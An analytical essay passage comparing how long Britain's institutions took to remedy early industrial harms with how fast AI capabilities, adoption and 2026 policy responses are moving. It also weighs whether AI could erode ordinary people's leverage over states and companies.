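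These figures rest largely on a wage series by the economic historian Charles Feinstein. Gregory Clark, who has compiled his own series, believes that wages rose faster and output more slowly, so that workers gained more from industrialisation than owners did. From 1770 to 1833, real wages rose by 21 per cent on Feinstein's figures and by 40 per cent on Clark's. Allen is not convinced by Clark's revisions to either wages or output.

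Estimates of real wages differ less about when the improvement came. Clark's figures show little or no rise until well into the 1810s, and Feinstein's show little until the mid or late 1820s. Acemoglu and Johnson find wide agreement that wages rose steadily from the mid or late 1830s. The more optimistic figures thus shorten the wait by about ten years, but weavers' real wages collapse whichever price index is used. Disease and overcrowding, which wages don't measure, may also have made city life worse until at least the 1850s.

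Pay also lagged for reasons other than machines. Bad harvests and the wars against Napoleon raised the price of food, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it high until Parliament repealed them in 1846. Unlike the wars and the weather, which were bad luck, the Corn Laws were a failure of institutions, because landowners dominated Parliament and profited from expensive grain.

### Dates of harm and remedy

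Acts of Parliament have exact dates, so institutions' responses are easier to date than the rise in wages. The date when each problem became clear is a matter of judgement. The table uses an early date by which Parliament had passed the harmful law, debated the problem or had plain evidence of it. The dates for schools and public health apply to England and Wales.

| Problem | Clear by | First response | Fuller remedy | Years to fuller remedy |
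|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers may not combine | 1799 | 1824: Parliament repeals the ban, then restores part of it in 1825 | 1871: unions gain secure legal status; 1875: peaceful picketing becomes legal | 72 to 76 |
| Children work long hours in mills | 1780s | 1802 and 1819: acts with almost no enforcement | 1833: act with paid inspectors; 1847: ten-hour day for women and young people | About 50 to 65 |
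| Import restrictions keep bread expensive | 1815 | 1828: Parliament loosens the restrictions | 1846: repeal | 31 |
| Disease spreads in crowded towns | 1831–32 | 1848: act that most towns can ignore | 1875: act that gives every district duties | 43 |
| Many poor children get little schooling | 1807 | 1833: first state grant to schools | 1870: public schools fill the gaps; 1880: attendance becomes compulsory | 63 to 73 |
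| Few people can vote | 1819 | 1832: middle-class men gain the vote | 1918: all men and most women over 30; 1928: women on equal terms | 99 to 109 |
| Handloom weavers' pay collapses | 1808 | None: Parliament rejects minimum wages in 1808 and 1835 | None | Never |

Parliament responded within about 25 years in every case except the weavers'. But its first response was usually weak, and people often waited another generation or two for a law that officials enforced or that covered everyone. The 1833 Factory Act mattered because it sent inspectors into the mills.

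The vote spread slowly too. Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that less than 10 per cent of British men could vote before 1832, though other estimates are closer to 12 per cent. The share rose to about 17 per cent after that year's reform, a third after 1867 and a little over half after 1884.

Indifference does not explain all of this delay. Doctors disagreed about how cholera spread, and it was the 1850s before the London physician John Snow published his strongest evidence that the disease travelled in drinking water. Britain also had almost no civil servants who could inspect a factory or plan a sewer.

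Britain's institutions at first adjusted to industry mainly in the ways people with property wanted, and not every reform helped the poor. The Parliament elected after the 1832 reform passed a harsher poor law in 1834, which aimed to make people enter a workhouse if they wanted help. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) point out in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that spending on poor relief fell from a peak of 2 per cent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century.

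### Fear of revolution

The 1832 reform of Parliament is a standard example of the theory that elites share power to prevent revolution. In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began to riot over low pay and the threshing machines that took their winter work. They burned haystacks, broke machines and sent threatening letters in the name of a fictitious Captain Swing. The Swing riots spread across southern and eastern England and ended in the spring of 1831. By chance, they fell between two general elections. The second was in effect a referendum on whether to reform Parliament, with the Whig party and a few Radicals in favour and most Tories against.

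Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, used this timing to test the theory. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within ten kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They asked whether constituencies with more riots nearby elected more reformers in 1831, after allowing for how each had voted before, its economy and its rules about who could vote.

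Each additional riot nearby raised the reformers' share of a constituency's seats by about 0.47 percentage points. The average share rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this rise to the riots, although the 5.2 points they calculate are closer to two-fifths.

Riots might have broken out mainly in places that were turning towards reform anyway. To deal with this, Aidt and Franck used the fact that the riots spread by road from the village of Sevenoaks. A town's travelling time from Sevenoaks helps predict how many riots it had, but should not otherwise have affected how it voted. This method and a comparison of similar constituencies gave effects two to five times as large. Reassuringly, the riots do not predict the result of the 1830 election, which came before most of them, and riots more than 50 kilometres away had no clear effect.

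Aidt and Franck reached a different result when they studied members of Parliament instead of voters. In March 1831, before the second election, the reform bill survived a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* found that petitions and peaceful campaigning influenced members' votes more than violence did. Riots had some effect in towns but none in the countryside. Members also tended to support the bill if they stood to gain from it, for example because their county would get more seats.

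The two results are compatible. Most members did not live in the places they represented, so burning haystacks probably alarmed local voters more than members. Fear of revolution helped reform pass, but the bill would have failed in March without the petitions and the members' own interests.

The farm labourers whose riots had caused the alarm did not get the vote until 1884, and courts transported hundreds of the rioters to Australia. The reform instead enfranchised men in the towns with property worth at least ten pounds a year, and more of the tenant farmers whose machines the labourers had broken. It raised the electorate from 2 or 3 per cent of the English population to between 4 and 6 per cent. An elite that fears the poor can avoid sharing power with them by winning over the middle class and suppressing the rest.

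### What voters wanted for themselves

Lizzeri and Persico argue that the elite could have wanted a larger electorate even without being threatened. Suppose only 100 people can vote, and a politician can win by handing out jobs and contracts to the 40 who might support either side. The other 60 help pay for these favours and receive nothing. If 1,000 people can vote, the politician has to win over 400 of them, and public goods such as drains become cheaper than favours, as in selectorate theory. This makes the neglected 60 better off, so they have a selfish reason to let others vote, and they are a majority of the original voters.

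British cities badly needed drains in the 1830s. Life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years, more than ten years below the national average, and the cholera epidemic of 1831–32 killed 32,000 people. The statistician William Farr warned in 1838 that epidemics which began in London's poor east end soon reached the wealthy west. Over the following decades, public spending shifted towards such problems. Local governments' share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and paved roads.

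Lizzeri and Persico's argument explains why local services grew while poor relief shrank. But it does not fit the timing well, since a second cholera epidemic killed 62,000 people in 1848 and 1849, about sixteen years after the reform. Many of the new voters paid local taxes and objected to the cost of sewers. Lizzeri and Persico argue only that the elite had other reasons as well, and don't rule out fear of revolution.

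Self-interest leads people to solve problems that affect them. Cholera threatened voters as well as the poor, which gave voters a reason to pay for clean water. Weavers' low wages didn't harm voters in this way, and gave them cheaper cloth. The elite's interest in public order had mixed effects too. The 1835 law that reformed town councils also required them to set up police forces.

### Work that needed people

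Allen attributes both the pause in wages and its end to investment. The new machines were so profitable that the annual return on capital rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent by the mid-nineteenth. Owners reinvested much of the profit in machines and buildings. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages began to rise in line with output. Allen's model reproduces this history without any change in the law. If it is right, reform could not have removed the whole delay, and an early shift of income from profits to wages might even have slowed the investment that later raised wages.

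Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the kind of technology that businesses introduced. The power loom mostly replaced people. Railways, which spread from the 1830s, and heavy industry also created new tasks, and manufacturers began to employ more people in design, repair and office work. These new tasks became widespread only after about 1850. Acemoglu and Johnson add that workers could claim a share of the gains because they were winning the vote and the right to bargain through unions.

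The order of events suggests that demand for labour came first. Wages were already rising in the 1840s, but urban working men got the vote only in 1867 and unions did not gain secure legal status until 1871. These rights can't have started the rise, though they may have helped it to continue. Rising demand also put workers in a better position to fight for their rights. An engine driver could stop a train by refusing to work, while a merchant whose handloom weaver refused could buy the cloth from a factory.

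Both explanations depend on the new machines needing people to run them. In Allen's account, investment raised wages because each worker could produce more with more equipment. It would not have done so if the equipment had needed no workers.

### Polanyi and society's self-protection

The economic historian Karl Polanyi offered a broader explanation in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He argued that a market economy treats labour, land and money as goods, although nobody produces them for sale. Leaving them entirely to markets would, in his view, ruin people and their surroundings, so each expansion of the market provokes people to try to limit the damage. Polanyi called this the double movement and counted factory laws, public health measures, unions and tariffs as parts of it.

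His account helps explain cases that bargaining power explains badly. Children in the mills had no votes and could hardly organise a strike, yet they were among the first workers Parliament protected. Adult mill workers, clergymen and Tory landowners, some of whom disliked the factory owners' growing influence, campaigned for them. Landowners' votes helped pass the ten-hour day in 1847, a year after the repeal of the Corn Laws, which many factory owners had celebrated.

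Polanyi's theory is hard to test, however, because it sets no time limit for the response, so a delay of ten years fits it as well as one of a hundred. It also does not explain why Parliament protected mill children but not weavers. Polanyi himself thought self-protection could turn out badly. He believed the conflict between markets and the measures against them had weakened democracies by the 1930s and helped bring fascism to power.

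### Who compares this history with AI

Acemoglu and Johnson compare industrialisation with AI most directly. They argue that the early factories' long hours and the damage to weavers' livelihoods resulted from choices, and that societies have a choice again with AI. It could give workers better information and help them take on new tasks, or businesses could use it mainly to replace people and watch those who remain. Acemoglu and Johnson warn that the second course could be as bad for workers as the early Industrial Revolution, or worse.

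The economist David Autor is more hopeful, according to Knowable Magazine. He thinks AI could let people without a university degree do some of the work of doctors, lawyers and engineers, much as nurse practitioners already do some of doctors' work. Anton Korinek, who studies the economics of AI, sees a limit to the historical comparison. AI that could do any cognitive task might leave few jobs that only people can do. Machines might then also take on new tasks like those that helped end the British pause.

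The most prominent comparison comes from the Catholic Church. In 1891 Pope Leo XIII responded to industrialisation with *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical, or papal letter to the Church. It defended private property but also workers' rights to earn a fair wage and form associations. PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* reports that Leo XIV signed an encyclical on AI on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years later.

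In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) argues that two of his predecessor's ideas still hold: human labour comes before finance and productivity, and the Church cannot preach the Gospel without also seeking a more just society. He wants AI regulated, but says people must also ask who holds technological power and how they use it. He writes that states largely guided innovation in the past, whereas today private companies lead it, many with more resources than governments. His account of the past fits the twentieth century better than the age of the cotton mills, when factory owners such as Richard Arkwright led the changes in spinning and Parliament responded decades later.

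The Church was slow as well. *Rerum Novarum* appeared 120 years after Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill and two decades after British unions had won legal status. The warning in *Magnifica Humanitas* came much earlier, less than four years after the release of ChatGPT. According to the Catholic news site Aleteia (2026), the new encyclical also apologises for the Church's part in slavery and admits that both the Church and society were late to condemn it.

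In *Two popes, two industrial revolutions*, Schneider (2026) credits the 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* with inspiring European social democracy, parts of the American New Deal of the 1930s and Mondragon, a large network of worker-owned businesses in Spain. Schneider, who promotes co-operatives himself, expects the new encyclical's influence to depend on similar experiments. He points to Apertus, a Swiss AI model from universities and government, some of whose developers have founded a users' co-operative. His examples also show how slowly such ideas can work. The New Deal came more than forty years after *Rerum Novarum*, and an economic depression and a growing labour movement also helped bring it about.

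Leo XIII defended workers' associations, which could put pressure on employers because employers needed the workers. Leo XIV's appeal to human dignity applies equally to people whose work nobody needs. That makes it more general than an argument from bargaining power, but it gives those people no way to put pressure on anyone who ignores it.

### Who shared in the gains

Most people in Britain eventually shared in what the machines produced, but only after a long delay, and largely because people whose labour was needed put pressure on employers and Parliament. Nothing guaranteed this outcome, and one country's history cannot show how often such pressure succeeds.

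Being needed as workers was not enough on its own to win people political rights. Women and children made up most of the early factory workforce, so the cotton industry depended on women's labour from the start. Yet women could not vote in parliamentary elections until 1918, or on the same terms as men until 1928. Their work gave them some leverage over employers, but Parliament felt able to ignore that leverage for more than a century.

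People whose labour was no longer needed did far worse. The handloom weavers petitioned Parliament, marched for reform and gave evidence to official inquiries. Around 250,000 were still working in 1834. By 1867, when Parliament gave urban working men the vote, only a few thousand were left in the cotton trade, and no law had restored their pay.

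## Whether institutions can adjust to AI in time

Britain took between 31 and 109 years to remedy most of the problems of early industry, and it never helped the handloom weavers. Whether such delays would do lasting harm with AI depends on how fast AI systems become more capable, how fast businesses and governments adopt them, and how fast laws, courts and voters change what businesses and governments may do with them. Capability is growing fastest, but people lose leverage over an institution only when it stops needing them. That depends on adoption, so rapid growth in capability doesn't by itself show that time is short.

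### How fast AI models are improving

METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

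If a law takes two years to pass and the trend of doubling every 3.6 months continues, there would be about 6.7 doublings in that time, a roughly 100-fold increase. The best public models would go from 27-hour tasks to 2,700-hour tasks, well over a year of full-time work, before the law took effect. The result is sensitive to the doubling time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's earlier chart showed a doubling every four months, which would make the increase 64-fold.

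A major law can take more than two years to pass. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. The title of a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, refers to this mismatch between the speed of lawmaking and the speed of AI development.

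The hundredfold figure should be treated with some caution. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models from 228 tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, equal multiples correspond to roughly equal steps in difficulty, but 2,700 hours is far beyond anything in those data.

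METR's headline measure also favours work with clear answers. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Running a ministry often takes judgement on questions without clear answers.

Models also do much worse on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to find the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. It was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates that extend METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on such charts predict.

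Naam is probably right about the level, but other figures from OpenAI show rapid growth at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October its agents' success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The October rate on the longer tasks was higher than the March rate on tasks half as long, so the length of task agents could do at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Some of this growth may reflect researchers learning which tasks to hand over, but it is still much faster than legislation.

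Progress may also be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI. But METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the question without the redacted evidence, and legislators can't easily judge how much time they have.

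### From capability to adoption

A time horizon does not measure adoption or social effect. A model fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, so an office that uses it for them needs someone to catch the failures. The office may also have to reorganise its work, connect old computer systems and settle who is liable for mistakes. A model that can do tasks a hundred times as long does not replace a hundred times as many people. Simple software can also do wide harm: Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people with software that did little more than average annual income over 26 fortnights.

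The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI adoption will be slow in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades. They distinguish diffusion, the spread of AI products through the economy, from the earlier steps of inventing methods and building products with them. Diffusion can go only as fast as people and organisations change how they work, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners redesigned their buildings and the flow of work around the motors. If AI follows the same path, people will keep most of their leverage for a long time, and institutions will see the effects early enough to respond.

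Narayanan and Kapoor have since said when their view would stop applying. In late 2025 they published a statement of common ground with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Both sides agreed that AI able to do almost everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon, but they still disagreed about how likely that was. Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests in November 2026 and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

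Figures on the use of AI at work support them so far. JP Morgan estimates that people use AI in about 6 per cent of US work hours, although they could use it for nearly two-thirds of tasks, as Rai reports in *AI adoption could put 24 million knowledge-worker jobs at risk*.

Figures on white-collar jobs are more worrying. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe an estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from people companies never hired, and the two groups name AI as a possible cause.

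AI probably cannot explain the whole gap. The decline began only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when models could do little work unaided. Interest rates had risen sharply, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The estimate also assumes that the old trend would have continued. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the 1.5 million jobs are about one per cent of the US total.

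Better evidence comes from comparing people whose work is more and less exposed to AI. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that employment just after college fell by 5 percentage points among the most exposed graduates. Their initial earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because more took jobs in lower-paying sectors. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) tracks 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and finds no detectable job losses where people use AI most. But real wage growth in those occupations slowed after 2023, especially among the lowest paid. The two results are compatible because new graduates are a small part of most occupations. They also fit what happened to Britain's weavers, whose pay began to fall when hardly any power looms existed.

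Employers expect AI to have a moderate effect on jobs. In a World Economic Forum survey, more than 1,500 employers predicted that AI would create about 19 million jobs worldwide by 2032 and displace about 18 million, according to The National's *The 15 job roles expected to see the biggest losses by 2032* (2026). The largest gains are in farm work, construction and nursing, where workers could still exert pressure by striking. But employers may not foresee what models will be able to do in six years. Even with a net gain, some workers would have no similar job to move to, since employers expect 11 million cashier jobs to disappear and no similar occupation in the survey to grow.

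On this evidence, adoption across the economy is much slower than the growth in capability, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. But a single institution can adopt AI much faster than the economy around it. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September. A government with enough money could automate its police or tax office while most hospitals and shops carried on as before. Its citizens would lose leverage over the state even though employment statistics had hardly changed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution to slow the most dangerous uses, but that depends on whether the organisation using the AI bears the consequences of its mistakes. In Robodebt, the people who received the letters bore much of the harm.

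### What institutions did in 2026

The response to AI has been quick compared with Britain's response to the factories. Within four years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, voters, governments, the United Nations and AI companies had all acted. But most of what they did in 2026 was as weak as Parliament's first responses.

American voters had the most direct effect. On 3 November they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes mattered because local people can refuse the land and permission a data centre needs. But opponents were mainly worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and a company that loses in one town can try another. People can influence where AI companies build, but they have much less influence over what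 the companies and their customers do with AI.

International efforts have so far produced promises and proposals. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to the technology site The Next Web. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight.

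On 30 November, British prime minister Andy Burnham proposed a further agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will seek during its 2027 presidency of the G20. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, so a binding British law may have to wait for the international negotiation.

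Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that requirements for independent audits are also taking shape slowly in the United States, through state laws, agreements with the White House and arguments in Congress. Until those requirements exist, AI companies decide what outside evaluators such as METR may see, which is one of the weaknesses in accountability that the Medicare breach exposed.

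Companies can act faster than governments, but one company's pause gives legislators very little extra time. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This model-based estimate is uncertain, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues.

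### The closing window

Some advocates of early reform argue that it will be harder to achieve later. Giving the public more control over powerful institutions takes some control from the people who run them, and they usually accept this only under pressure. If AI weakens that pressure, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, a society that waits until the harm is obvious may know what to do but no longer be able to make anyone do it. *is progress inevitable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that people outside the elite should press for sturdier and more transparent institutions while they still have power.

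An example shows the argument's assumptions. Suppose campaigners have one chance to win a law that gives the public lasting control over how the state uses AI. Today they have enough leverage for a 60 per cent chance of winning it, but lawmakers understand AI so poorly that only half of such laws would work as intended. In four years, lawmakers will know enough for 80 per cent of such laws to work, but the campaigners' leverage will have halved, reducing their chance of winning the law to 30 per cent.

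- **Acting now** gives a working law with a chance of 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent.
- **Waiting** gives a working law with a chance of 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 per cent.

The result depends on the assumption that AI halves the chance of passing the law within four years. If adoption is slow and the chance falls only from 60 to 54 per cent, waiting gives a working law 43 per cent of the time and is clearly better. Waiting is better as long as that chance stays above 37.5 per cent. The closing-window argument therefore holds only if people lose leverage faster than lawmakers learn.

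Visible harm could also make reform easier, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts. On 20 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the British government promised to pay most of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, and it began taking claims a month later. Governments can evidently act within weeks when everyone sees the harm. But this scheme paid money through a tax system that already held the payroll records, and it did not require anyone powerful to give up control. A law to limit what a government or a trillion-dollar company may do with AI would meet more resistance.

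### Marx and the adjustment he missed

Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx. In their account, Marx correctly identified dangerous pressures in the industrial economy, including pressure on wages and the concentration of wealth and power, but was wrong to extrapolate from them to a crisis. Markets created new kinds of work, democratic governments built welfare states, and wages are now far higher than in his time. Nobody could have described this adjustment in advance, since a Victorian could not have imagined ultrasound technicians one day taking the place of coal miners in the economy. Goldstein and Salib conclude that critics of AI who cannot see how society will adapt have not shown that it won't. In a conversation published by the research organisation Forethought, they take as their "null hypothesis" that today's liberal institutions may already hold most of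 the answers.

The comparison with Marx is a good warning against extending present trends. He failed to foresee the adjustment, though it was already under way when he published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867. British wages had been rising for more than twenty years, and Parliament gave urban working men the vote that same year.

British history gives less support to Goldstein and Salib's explanation of what caused the adjustment. They credit liberal institutions and describe the early industrial nations as liberal, but most British men could not vote until 1884, and workers won the vote while employers needed their labor. Today's democracies start from a stronger position because almost every adult can already vote, but the Marx comparison can't show whether those votes will still have influence if voters' work loses its value.

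### What elections can correct

Goldstein and Salib's argument about error correction does not depend on history. Democracies make bad policies, but voters can end a policy without understanding it, by noticing that things are going badly and removing the government. The losers accept the result because they can win next time, so every policy is provisional. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in future, because nobody knows which policies will suit a world with advanced AI. They add that liberal institutions may still need radical updating.

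Institutions correct errors best when people can see the harm and know whom to blame. A factory closure is easy to see, but a graduate who can't find a job can't tell whether the cause is AI, interest rates or bad luck, and may not blame the government for any of them. If AI mainly reduces hiring, as both the missing-jobs estimate and JP Morgan's report suggest, voters may be slow to notice the harm.

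A more serious difficulty is that elections can't correct a mistake that lets a government ignore elections. Goldstein and Salib respond to a related fear, that advanced AI could make a society's values permanent, by arguing that this would take a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. No such institution has ever existed, and elections, separated powers and individual rights help prevent one from forming. This makes a permanent worldwide regime less likely. But a government can stop its own citizens from voting it out without dominating the world, and many have already done this with human police.

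### Rules that come too early

Acting early has its own dangers. In 1865 Parliament required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle on a public road, carrying a red flag. The rule was meant for heavy steam engines, but when light motor cars appeared, the law still required someone to walk in front of them, and Parliament did not exempt them until 1896. A rule written for today's AI models could outlast them in the same way, and companies that have learned to comply with it may defend it to hold back newer rivals.

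Early rules can also give the state powers that it later misuses. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. The government later relied on one section to secretly collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress had given that section an expiry date but renewed it several times, and the bulk collection ended only in 2015, two years after a leak revealed it. A law that lets a government decide who may build or use advanced AI could likewise give its leaders control that would make a coup easier. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers partly because this concentrates power. They would rather make society resilient to misuse and accidents, whatever their source.

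These dangers change the result of the earlier example, which treated a badly designed law as no worse than no law. In the table below, a working law counts as 1 and no law as 0.

| What a badly designed law does | Act now | Wait four years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Harm worth half the benefit of a working law (−0.5) | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| The same harm, but later lawmakers turn half of such laws into working ones | 0.38 | 0.26 |

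Waiting is better if nobody repairs the harm a bad law does, even though people lose half their leverage, but acting now is much better if later lawmakers can repair half the bad laws. Early action is therefore easiest to justify for measures that are easy to revise and do little damage if wrong, such as duties to report incidents or let independent auditors in. These measures also produce information that lawmakers need for later rules. It is much riskier to rush through a licensing system that puts one ministry in charge of all advanced AI.

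But if people no longer have the power to pass a good law in four years, they may also be unable to fix a bad one passed earlier, and whoever benefits from its flaws will resist changing it. Early laws can reduce this risk by giving someone outside the government, such as a court or an independent auditor, a lasting right to challenge how those laws work in practice.

### Evidence that would favour each side

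Both sides make predictions that events over the next few years could confirm or weaken.

| What to watch | Evidence for time to adjust | Evidence for a closing window |
|---|---|---|
| AI at real work | Success on long tasks inside companies levels off | Results at work catch up with METR's benchmark |
| Hiring and pay | Exposed graduates find work as the economy improves | Their jobs and pay keep falling even in good years |
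| Strikes | Employers still have to settle | Employers replace strikers with AI and carry on |
| Government staff | Ministries still rely on officials who can refuse an order | Police forces or tax offices run with far fewer people |
| Law | Binding rules pass within a few years, and companies obey them | Legislatures weaken or postpone the rules, or companies ignore them |

The evidence on strikes and government staff is the most useful because it bears directly on leverage, but it is harder to find than figures on jobs or benchmarks. A ministry that replaces retiring staff with AI may attract no attention, and if no unlawful order is given, there is no record of which officials would have refused it. Governments could make the change visible by publishing how many human decision-makers remain in their police forces, tax offices and courts.

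The UN's deadline will be an earlier test of how institutions respond. By November 2027, METR's time horizon will have grown about tenfold if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months. A framework with inspectors and penalties by then would be strong evidence that governments can work at that speed, but another text modeled on the Paris Call would not.

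## The objection that the problem is older than AI

The dispute over timing assumes that people now have influence that AI could take away. Some critics reject this assumption because companies, markets and government departments were powerful and hard to steer long before language models existed. They make three separate complaints: that AI brings nothing new, that ordinary people already have too little influence to lose much, and that talk about future AI distracts from companies that have too much power today. Evidence against one of these complaints may not answer the others.

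### Markets and bureaucracies as older machines

In *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), an essay for The Economist, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that language models have much older cousins in markets and bureaucracies. The title refers to a cartoon, popular among people who work on AI, of a shoggoth hiding behind a human mask with a smiley face attached. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, artificial servants that rebelled against their makers. In the cartoon, the monster stands for a language model and the smiley face for the polite chatbot that users meet.

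Farrell explains the likeness in a longer version, *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023). Nobody can know everything about a modern economy or country, so large institutions rely on simplifications. A carmaker doesn't need to know how miners extract lithium, only what a battery costs. An official sorts people into categories without knowing them individually. A language model condenses a vast amount of human writing in a comparable way. All of these systems are useful, but none can care about the people they harm. Farrell expects AI to transform the older systems and thinks it less likely to replace them.

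Simplifications also shift power. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) gives an example from the grain market of nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators, which store grain in bulk, then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain for the whole lot to earn a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the system looked technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have the same trouble when governments use AI, since a model may discard information that nobody has words for.

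Science-fiction writers have also compared companies to AI. In his December 2017 talk *Dude you broke the Future*, Charles Stross describes corporations as very old, very slow artificial intelligences. Whatever else a company does, it has to pursue revenue to survive. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), Ted Chiang discusses Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that covers the earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technology companies already behave like this. Their managers can question whether growth at any cost is a good idea, but the market doesn't reward them for it.

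Chiang concludes that the fear of superintelligent AI, though probably sincere, does not reflect a real threat. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepts the comparison between companies and AI but rejects this conclusion. He points out that stars already run on fusion, yet nobody takes this as proof that people will never build fusion power plants. He is right that the resemblance can't show that AI is safe. If anything, it is a reason to worry about a company that runs on AI.

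The comparison also overlooks the leverage people have over institutions that depend on their work. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi writes that markets, corporations and states "actually run on human beings". Stross says that companies relied entirely on human employees for their first century and a half, but now keep each person only while that person does the job more efficiently than software. People can stop an institution that depends on them by refusing to do their part, as the soldiers in Moscow did in 1991. A state or company that no longer ran on people would still be indifferent, like the old ones, but people could no longer stop it by refusing to work.

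The problem's age does not show that AI leaves its mechanism unchanged, or that the problem is no more urgent than before. An old problem becomes more urgent when the means of dealing with it stop working. Bacterial infection, for example, is older than medicine, but it has become more urgent as bacteria have grown resistant to antibiotics. So far, the evidence that people's leverage is failing in this way is weak.

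Farrell's better argument concerns speed. In *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, a November 2026 podcast interview with Tim Sahay, he says that earlier industrial revolutions took decades and that AI mainly recombines existing knowledge rather than making open-ended discoveries. But most office work also consists of recombining existing knowledge, so this limit would protect few jobs even if he is right about discovery.

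The point about decades is stronger, but the delay may itself depend on people's leverage. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell attributes slow adoption partly to political struggles over which changes should happen and who should benefit. If resistance helps slow adoption, adoption could speed up as people lose the means to resist.

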